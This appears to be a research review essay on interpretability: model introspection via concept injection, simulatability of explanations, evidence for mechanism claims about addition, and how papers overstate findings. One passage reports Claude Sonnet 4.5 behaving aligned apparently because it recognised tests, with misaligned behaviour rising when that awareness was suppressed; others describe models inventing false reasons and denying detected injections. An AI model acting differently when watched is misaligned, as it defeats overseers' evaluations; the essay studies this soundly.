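Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of its answers would. Training improved its predictions greatly, and it learned to predict its own behavior better than Llama-3.1-8B did. The researchers did not test a close relative of Qwen3-8B on these tasks, so Llama-3.1-8B's lower similarity to Qwen3-8B could explain this gap too.

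Strictly speaking, the trained model describes itself as it was before this training, because the training changes its weights. Its explanations also depend on the methods that produced the training answers. The patching and hint answers came directly from experiments, but the feature descriptions came from an automatic method. Heap and colleagues found that a similar method can give good scores even to features of a random network.

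### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge by inserting a vector for a word into its activations and asking what it detects. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

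Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then wrote, "The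 ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word, but the reason it gave was still false.

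Later studies separate noticing an injected concept from identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) starts some of the model's replies with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" to measure how well the model names the concept, whether or not it would have reported an injection on its own. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models could notice a disturbance without reliably naming its content.

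A model may also deny an injection that its activations reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights nearly always denied injections, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. Its reports carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9) if the concepts were equally common.

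A model may pass some tests of self-report with little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The final base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%), a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Even before training, with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%.

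A large disturbance therefore leaves a signal that is easy to read later in the network. A model could learn to report this signal without any general ability to examine its own computation, although Rubin and colleagues did not show that OLMo used the same signal as their probe. The result also depended on the layer. When they made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the final model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

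These experiments are good evidence that models can sometimes report facts about their activations. Explaining how a model reached an answer is harder, because it requires identifying which activations mattered and how the model combined them. For example, a model that correctly reports the injected concept "dust" may still give a wrong account of how it adds numbers.

### Does an explanation help a reader predict the model?

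Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. They show the reader a question and the model's answer, then ask how the model would answer an altered question. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it makes these predictions more accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this as

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

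If a reader predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanation and 82 with it, the gain is 12 percentage points. The score without the explanation is needed because readers can easily predict many answers from the question alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two stages, keeping the background text and changing the question about it.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning that passes such a test. As in a hint test, they run the model with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts the answer the first model gives without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts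 correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

On one set of logic questions, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Hase and Potts also combine these two measures into one score:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

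Accuracy alone would be misleading here. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no influence" is right 84% of the time, but its score is zero.

This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. The improvement extended to new cues of the same general kind, but barely to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model apparently learned to report only certain kinds of influence.

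Gains were also much smaller for more varied changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". Accuracy rose by about 2 points on the logic questions. On two of the four question sets, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without its reasoning.

### Accurate predictions from a false account

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model predicts the explained model's behavior. But an explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model produces them.

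In one example, Hase and Potts asked gpt-oss-120b whether it was morally unacceptable for someone to eat a husband's last doughnut, and added that the user thought the answer was no. After training, the model wrote that it would normally answer "yes" but would adjust its response to match the user's view, and then answered "no". From this explanation, a reader can correctly predict that the model would answer "yes" if the prompt left out the user's opinion.

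That prediction would also be correct if the model had copied the last answer mentioned in the prompt, regardless of whose opinion it was. The explanation would then be right about what changed the answer but wrong about how. Removing the opinion cannot distinguish these possibilities. A better test would attribute the "no" to someone whom the user considers wrong. A model that defers to the user should then answer "yes", while one that copies the last answer should answer "no".

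Changing the numbers in an addition problem may never show whether Haiku carries digits as it says it does. Carrying gives the right sum for any two numbers, and so does the method in the trace, as long as that method works. A reader who knows arithmetic can predict the answer without either account, so the simulatability gain is zero for both.

An intervention could test whether the model uses the method in the trace or the school method. If the trace is right, changing the rough estimate for 36 + 59 from about 92 to about 102 should change the answer to 105. Changing the carry in the school method could not produce 105, because the carry is either 0 or 1, which gives 85 or 95.

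## What must be shown before saying that a model uses a process?

An experiment that changed Haiku's rough estimate for 36 + 59 would test one step of a proposed method. To say that a model uses a whole process, researchers also need evidence about the other steps, how the steps connect and how widely the finding holds. A study can meet some of these requirements but not others, so it helps to treat the evidence as a matter of degree.

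### Five grades of evidence

Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring a network's mechanism from observations of it. The grades below apply these principles to the claim that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information present | A probe beats suitable controls | A probe predicts whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 |
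| Information used | Changing the information changes the output | Removing the carry signal causes errors in sums that need a carry |
| Role known | The change has an effect that rival accounts do not predict | Inserting "no carry" into 27 + 64 gives 81 |
| Steps linked | Earlier steps affect the answer through later ones | Changing the ones digits changes the tens digit by way of the carry signal |
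| Result stable | The finding holds wherever the claim says it does | The tests succeed with new digits, new wording and, for a general claim, other models |

Testing the links requires changing the input while holding an internal signal fixed. Suppose we change 27 + 64 to 21 + 64. The ones digits no longer produce a carry, so the answer should fall from 91 to 85. If we make the same change but hold the carry signal at its value from 27 + 64, a model that carries should answer 95, because it gets the new ones digit right and still adds 1 to the tens. If it answers 85, its tens digit does not depend on that signal alone.

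How much stability a claim needs depends on its scope. A claim about one model has to hold for new inputs but not for other models. Stability can also depend on the level of description. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about the algorithm could therefore hold across training and model sizes even though a claim about those components would not.

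Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a population of neurons, as a hypothesis. Researchers could still decode a task's variables from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to them. Failing to find a "carry neuron" would therefore be weak evidence that a model does not carry. For this reason, Hu and colleagues describe their principles as a loop rather than a checklist. If a result fails to hold in new conditions, researchers may go back and look for a different kind of component.

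### Can the model get it wrong?

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion of use seemed circular when stated in one line, but it comes with a test. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts information as present if a probe can decode it. To test for use, researchers change the activations h to h′ so that two conditions hold:

- H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the property, where H is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction
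- probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before

The model uses the information if removing it makes the output worse "in an expected way". For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the removal, its output has changed but it still chooses the singular, so the change is not evidence that it used number.

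No one can test every probe or every other property, so Harding treats the two conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate, and the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree.

Harding's third criterion is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

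*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task, so representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. This is a reasonable objection to making misrepresentation part of the definition, but correcting an error is still a useful test, which researchers can't run if they study only correct answers. If a model answers 81 to 27 + 64 because it lost the carry, restoring the carry should produce 91. If it made a different mistake, restoring the carry should not help.

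### Which explanations are left?

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things about any claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes that researchers would need to make to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. The evidence identifies the estimand if it has the same value under every explanation in that class.

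One of their examples is a model whose data never separate sentiment from topic. We can put numbers on this. Suppose a model scores reviews by

score = w₁s + w₂t

where s is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and t is +1 for films and −1 for restaurants. We want to know w₁, the weight on opinion. If our reviews only ever praise films and criticise restaurants, s always equals t. Scores of +1 and −1 then tell us that w₁ + w₂ = 1, but not what w₁ is. The model might use only opinion (1 and 0), only topic (0 and 1) or both equally (0.5 and 0.5), and a million more reviews of the same kind would not help. A single review that praises a restaurant would, because its score is w₁ − w₂. If that score is +1, the model uses only opinion.

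Joshi and colleagues compare this to a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

How far researchers need to narrow down the explanations depends on their aim. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the group of directions that together represent a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements.

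### Two accounts of addition

It can be hard to rule out a rival explanation, as two studies of addition in language models show. Both examined answers given without written reasoning by GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models, and by versions of Meta's Llama, yet their conclusions appear to differ.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, a shape that goes round in circles while also moving along a line. Nine quantities describe each number a: its size, and the cosine and sine of the angle 360° × a/T for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 64, this gives:

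| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 64 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | It leaves 1 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 144° | 36° | It ends in 1 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 230.4° | 327.6° | Its last two digits are 91 |

The position along the line distinguishes 91 from 191.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activations for the first number from one sum into another. In GPT-J, the real activations raised the logit of the answer to the sum they came from by up to 8.34. The helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix directions hurt performance about as much as removing all the number's activations. This is strong evidence that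 GPT-J uses the helix to add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They suspect that the model combines the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation.

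"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" goes too far in treating the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models it studies use the Clock algorithm. A model that stores numbers as helices would probably store the answer as a helix however it had found it. Similarly, people write answers in decimal digits whether they added, counted on their fingers or used a table.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead describe a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make certain answers more likely. In Llama3-8B, the main model they studied, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough for most of the model's arithmetic across the four basic operations. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. For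 226 − 68, it raised the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers, and other neurons helped narrow the choice.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons and that their effects are fairly specific.

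On average, more neurons were applicable when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that the model might fail when too few rules applied. But the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong, which suggests that the rules were sometimes too weak.

The two accounts do about equally well on the five grades:

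| Grade | Helix account | Heuristics account |
|---|---|---|
| Information present | Yes: nine quantities describe each number well | Yes: most important neurons follow recognisable patterns |
| Information used | Yes, for the two input numbers | Yes, for the main types of rule |
| Role known | Partly: how the model combines the helices is unknown | Partly: researchers chose the types of rule by inspection |
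| Steps linked | Partly, in GPT-J | Partly: some neurons pass information on, but the account has no fixed sequence |
| Result stable | Three models, but a weaker fit for the sum in Llama | Four models and four operations, with many different neurons for each operation |

### What would decide between them?

The accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the input to each important neuron as a combination of waves in a, b and a + b. A neuron dominated by a wave of period 10 in a + b responds most to sums with a particular last digit, which looks like a rule about last digits. A neuron dominated by a wave of period 100 responds most to a broad range of sums, which looks like a rule about size.

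A simplified calculation shows how such rules could add up to an algorithm. Suppose that each circle votes on every candidate answer c, with equal weight, and that s is the true sum:

score(c) = Σ cos(360° × (s − c)/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

When s is 91, the candidate 91 scores 4, 81 scores 3.81 and 92 scores 1.12. The circle with period 10 cannot distinguish 91 from 81, and the circle with period 100 barely distinguishes 91 from 92, but together they select 91. A researcher could correctly describe this as a bag of heuristics or as a trigonometric algorithm.

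Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods a model uses together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but say they are only part of the explanation.

It is still unclear whether the later neurons read a shared representation of the sum or respond separately to patterns in the two input numbers. Researchers could test this by running GPT-J on 27 + 64 and replacing the helix for 91 with the helix for 85 after layer 18. If the later neurons read the sum, they should respond as they do to sums of 85, but if they respond to the original numbers, they should hardly change. Researchers would need to record the neurons' responses as well as the answer, because the inserted helix could affect the answer directly.

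Another experiment could test how layers 14 to 18 combine the numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes midpoints, so on the circle with period 10 its result should be close to zero when the last digits differ by 5, as in 27 + 62. The Clock algorithm should give an equally strong result for every pair. A memorised table of last digits, like the one that seemed to help Haiku add 36 and 59, might not follow either pattern.

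Studies also need to compare the two accounts on the same sums in the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J and numbers below 100, and Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama3-8B and numbers up to 1,000. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so each account could be right for the model and numbers it was based on. Neither study covers models that read numbers one digit at a time, which must also work out what each digit's position means.

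### Does the mechanism matter if the method works?

Some researchers think this level of detail is often unnecessary. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge their work by success on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team concluded that it had learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but tests showed this was mostly false.

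The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate was 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood how the model recognised tests.

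Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly on a test but miss strategic deception because it responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now".

The Sonnet case also depends on a claim about what happened inside the model. Subtracting the direction may have made the model less aware of the test, or it may have caused misaligned behaviour as a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is a core difficulty to distinguish the two. Subtracting random directions of the same size and checking that the model still behaved normally on other tasks would both be useful controls. Researchers could do both without working out the full mechanism.

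The pragmatic view is therefore correct that a method can be useful before anyone understands why it works, but saying that a model uses a particular process still requires the same evidence. If the aim is only to make a method work in new situations, testing it there may take less work than studying the mechanism. But researchers can't test it on models that do not exist yet, and those are the models Google DeepMind most wants to prepare for. The team also counts a prediction derived from a proposed mechanism as a good proxy task, so the experiments on GPT-J suggested above would meet its standard as well.

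### What does an exact rerun settle?

Another objection is that Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic about claims concerning a single run. They describe three steps for testing such a claim: infer the unobserved factors behind the run, make a change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

But a researcher who reuses the original random numbers has nothing left to infer. If the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly, rerunning the model with the change completes the third step.

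A rerun can also directly test some claims that a component was necessary, although Joshi and colleagues classify these claims as counterfactual. For example, a researcher can set the component to zero and see whether the model's answer changes. Replacing it with its average value, or with its value from another prompt, might give a different result. Each test is exact as long as the researcher states what replaced the component.

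Part of the disagreement is about what "counterfactual" means. In the paper, the question is about the same prompt, but Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactuals in their conference abstract as predictions about unseen examples, which a single rerun cannot establish.

Even for a single prompt, researchers have to know which activations carry the property they care about. Suppose we want to know what the simplified voting model would have answered if it had been given 28 instead of 27 in 27 + 64. We find the circle with period 10, move 27 to the position of 28 and leave the other circles alone. That circle now favours answers ending in 2, but 91 still has the highest score, at 3.81 against 1.31 for 92. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 100, which we did not change, also carry information about the last digit of 27, so this result does not show that the model ignores that digit.

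We could discover this mistake by running the model on 28 + 64. We often can't do a similar check for recognising harm, because rewriting a request to make it harmless would usually change other things too.

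## How should papers word these findings?

A well-run experiment can still mislead readers, especially those who read only the abstract, if the researchers word its result too strongly. Three audits from 2026 tried to measure how often this happens. Their percentages depend heavily on who or what did the coding, so the audits are most useful for the wording habits they describe.

### Claims that go further than the method

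Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, they recorded which of Pearl's three levels the method could reach and which level the wording suggested. Probing counts as association (level 1), while patching, ablation and steering count as intervention (level 2). Level 3 covers counterfactuals, and the codebook also puts tests of necessity and proofs of uniqueness there. As for wording, "is decodable from" is level 1, "causally affects" is level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are level 3. The score for each claim is

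gap = max(0, level of the wording − level of the method)

If researchers patch some attention heads and write that they have found "the circuit", the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. If they write that a model "encodes" tense because a probe can predict it, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% |

Excluding one claim that had no valid score, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain it. The rate was highest in papers that set out to find circuits, at 64% on average, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

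An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues then gave the same claims and instructions to seven models, including Opus 4.5. The models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was just below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on only about a third of the claims.

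The models also produced very different totals. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% when it worked from a single fixed prompt. That was 11.6 points lower than in the original session, where it could search for papers and people helped refine the coding.

Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the robust range. They got the lower figure by reclassifying 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases. But that range reflects only one coding decision, and the differences between the models suggest a much wider range, from about a third to two thirds.

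The scale can also assign a gap to a well-supported claim, because "The model uses X to do Y" counts as level 3, while patching counts as level 2 however thoroughly researchers do it. A team could swap a carry signal, rule out the main rival accounts and test the links between the steps, and its conclusion might still have a gap of 1. Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which researchers wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That wording scored a gap even though several groups had replicated the findings. The score therefore measures how someone could read a phrase, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

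### What does "encodes" mean?

Joshi and colleagues rate the strength of "encodes" inconsistently. Their codebook puts it at level 3. An appendix on common mistakes says an intervention would be enough to show that a model encodes a concept, which makes it level 2. Their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, which is level 1. A paper that reports a successful probe and concludes that a layer "encodes" tense therefore has a two-level gap under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. Interchange interventions are also rated inconsistently, at level 2 in the codebook and level 3 in the checklist.

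This shows that "encodes" has no settled meaning, even among researchers who are trying to define it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that people often use it informally to mean "is decodable from". Neither readers nor coders can tell from the word alone which meaning a writer intended, so part of the 53.5% comes from definitions that the papers' writers never adopted. Researchers can avoid the problem by defining "encodes" when they first use it, or by writing "is decodable from" when they mean that.

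### Unstated assumptions

A claim at the right level can still depend on unstated assumptions. When a patch changes the answer, for example, researchers usually assume the patch worked through a pathway the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call such conditions identification assumptions, because the evidence identifies the cause only if they hold.

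Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, including several of the best-known ones on circuits and sparse autoencoders. None devoted a section to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a successful measurement, such as a high score for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Another three did so in part. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of such measurements and clearly separated the measurement from the assumptions.

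In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. Depending on how the researchers settled disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used a measurement in place of the assumptions. But the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so the coders would probably have found none even if many papers had one.

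Lin and Liu acknowledge that nobody recoded the full texts of the 30 papers, but they write in their abstract that dedicated sections on identification assumptions "are absent" from them. The evidence supports a narrower sentence, such as "None of the 30 abstracts indicated a section on identification assumptions." Their ten-paper audit is better evidence because the coder searched the main text, but they used only one coder and did not choose the papers at random.

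The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale similar to the one above. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to recognise. Their argument is less convincing because the coders did not read the parts of the papers where such statements usually appear.

### Papers that rely on the chain of thought

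Barez and colleagues examined a different kind of overclaiming, in which researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. They took the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to assign each paper to one of five levels based on excerpts. The level depended mainly on which of the paper's claims would be false if chains of thought were shown not to reflect the model's computation.

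GPT-4o judged that part of the method would fail this test in 18.6% of the papers, and that a claim about safety or readiness for use would fail it in another 3.1%. Together these make up the 21.7% that Barez and colleagues report. A further 15.2% showed people the chain of thought as an explanation but did not rely on it for a method or claim. The share that relied on it was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). In law and finance, it was 3 of 13.

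A manual check suggests that 21.7% is too high. An annotator classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and left out of the top two levels 10 papers that GPT-4o had put there. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o had put about 22 papers in those levels, so the annotator left out nearly half of them. That would leave about 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Barez and colleagues do not report how many it missed.

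Nine of the 10 rejected papers used chains of thought within a method, for instance as a reward signal, but made no explicit claim about interpretability. Such a method need not assume faithfulness, because rewarding valid steps might improve a model's answers even if the steps don't describe how it reaches them. The figures for medicine, autonomous systems, and law and finance are more reliable because the researchers checked those papers further, but the samples are small.

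### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) suggests that researchers who use language models to explain people's choices should credit a model with the strongest claim the evidence warrants, "and no stronger". The same rule works for claims about how models reason.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
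|---|---|---|
| The model answers new problems correctly | "The model solves these problems" | "The model applies the rule" |
| A probe beats suitable controls | "X is decodable from layer 12" | "The model uses X" |
| Removing X changes the output more than removing random directions does | "Removing X changes Y" | "X is how the model does Y" |
| Adding a direction changes behaviour | "Adding this direction makes refusals more common" | "This direction is the model's concept of harm" |
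| Swapping X produces the predicted answer | "Changing X is sufficient to change Y" | "X is necessary for Y", "the circuit for Y" |
| The tests also rule out rival accounts, confirm the links between steps and succeed on new inputs | "This model uses X to do Y on inputs of this kind" | "Language models use X to do Y" |

The last row is the standard for saying that a model uses a process. Even when a paper meets that standard, it should name the model and the kind of input in the claim. The title *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* would fit the paper's evidence better as "GPT-J Uses Helical Representations of Numbers to Add".

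Suppose a draft abstract contains the sentence "We show that language models encode the carry and use it to add." Here is how the researchers could rewrite it for four strengths of evidence, with an invented model and invented numbers:

| What the researchers did | Sentence for the abstract |
|---|---|
| Trained a probe | "In Model A, a linear probe on layer 12 predicts whether a two-digit sum needs a carry with 96% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing 'no carry'." |
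| Removed the information | "Removing the probe's directions from layer 12 lowers Model A's accuracy from 99% to 61% on sums that need a carry, but only to 98% on other sums." |
| Swapped the information between sums | "Swapping these activations between sums changes the tens digit as carrying predicts in 88% of cases and leaves the ones digit unchanged." |
| Ruled out rival accounts, tested the links and tried new digits and prompts | "When Model A adds two-digit numbers, the ones digits set a carry signal in layer 12, which the model uses to calculate the tens digit." |

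The first three sentences describe what the researchers did and what happened, while the last describes a process inside the model. Joshi and colleagues praise similar restraint in Chaudhary and Geiger's study of sparse autoencoders, where the two wrote of features that "mediate" knowledge after testing them with interventions.

The draft would be more informative if it named the specific doubt, for example by adding "We did not test whether the swap works through a pathway the model normally uses." Adding "may" would not fix the draft, because "Model A may encode the carry" doesn't show whether the researchers ran a probe or an intervention, or what else could explain the result.

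### A checklist and a disclosure rule

Joshi and colleagues' checklist has seven items. The right-hand column fills it in for the study that swapped the carry signal.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the study measures (the estimand) | How often swapping the layer 12 signal changes the answer as carrying predicts |
| Level of the method | Intervention |
| Level of the claim | Intervention: "swapping the signal changes the tens digit" |
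| Does the method reach the level of the claim? | Yes; if not, run stronger tests or weaken the wording |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The swap may use a pathway that is normally dormant |
| Conditions varied to test robustness | Digits, wording of the prompt |
| Where the result applies | Model A and two-digit sums, but not longer numbers or other models |

Lin and Liu ask for more. Their disclosure rule has five parts:

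- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
- If it is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

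They apply the rule to a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the attention heads that help GPT-2 Small choose between two names. The study would have had to state its assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate a parallel pathway, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later raised a problem with the second assumption. If the study had stated it, reviewers could have asked about it before publication.

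Lin and Liu borrow this practice from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. The practice has not ended disputes there, but it lets critics challenge specific assumptions. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. A sentence such as "We assume our interventions are valid" would satisfy the rule without helping readers. The most valuable entry in either scheme is a specific rival explanation that the study has not ruled out, because another team can test it.

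Researchers can also easily get around both schemes by changing their vocabulary. Lin and Liu's rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so researchers can avoid it by describing their claims in other terms. Joshi and colleagues suggest replacing "implements" with "correlates with" when the evidence is too weak. That is right if the researchers only want to report a correlation. But if the rest of the paper still depends on the causal claim, the new word only makes that claim harder to see.

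### Cautious words that hide a causal claim

Epidemiologists have argued for years about how to word their findings, because many of their studies observe people without assigning them to a treatment. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (2025), JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. Writers often use "risk factor" instead, but some then discuss risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if changing the factor would change the outcome.

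*The C-Word* (Hernán, 2018) argues that such euphemisms make research worse. When researchers want to know about a cause, saying so makes the question less ambiguous and reduces errors in analysis and overinterpretation. Some colleagues agreed that papers should state their purpose but still wanted observational findings worded as associations, so that journalists and the public would be less likely to misread them.

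There is good evidence that readers can still infer causation from the softer words. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, reviewed 1,170 studies without randomised treatment from 18 prominent journals. "Associate" was the main linking word in 45.7% of abstracts and "cause" in only 0.8%. Yet reviewers judged that the main sentence linking the two variables moderately or strongly implied causation in 52% of abstracts, and implied no causation in only 13.8%. When rating single words, 26 of 47 reviewers thought "associate" implied at least some causation.

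About a third of these papers' abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the result. These judgements are subjective, and pairs of reviewers gave the linking sentence the same rating only 35% of the time, despite training. Haber and colleagues treat that disagreement as a finding because it shows that even trained people read the same words differently. They recommend that researchers state what quantity they want to estimate and whether it is causal, instead of policing vocabulary.

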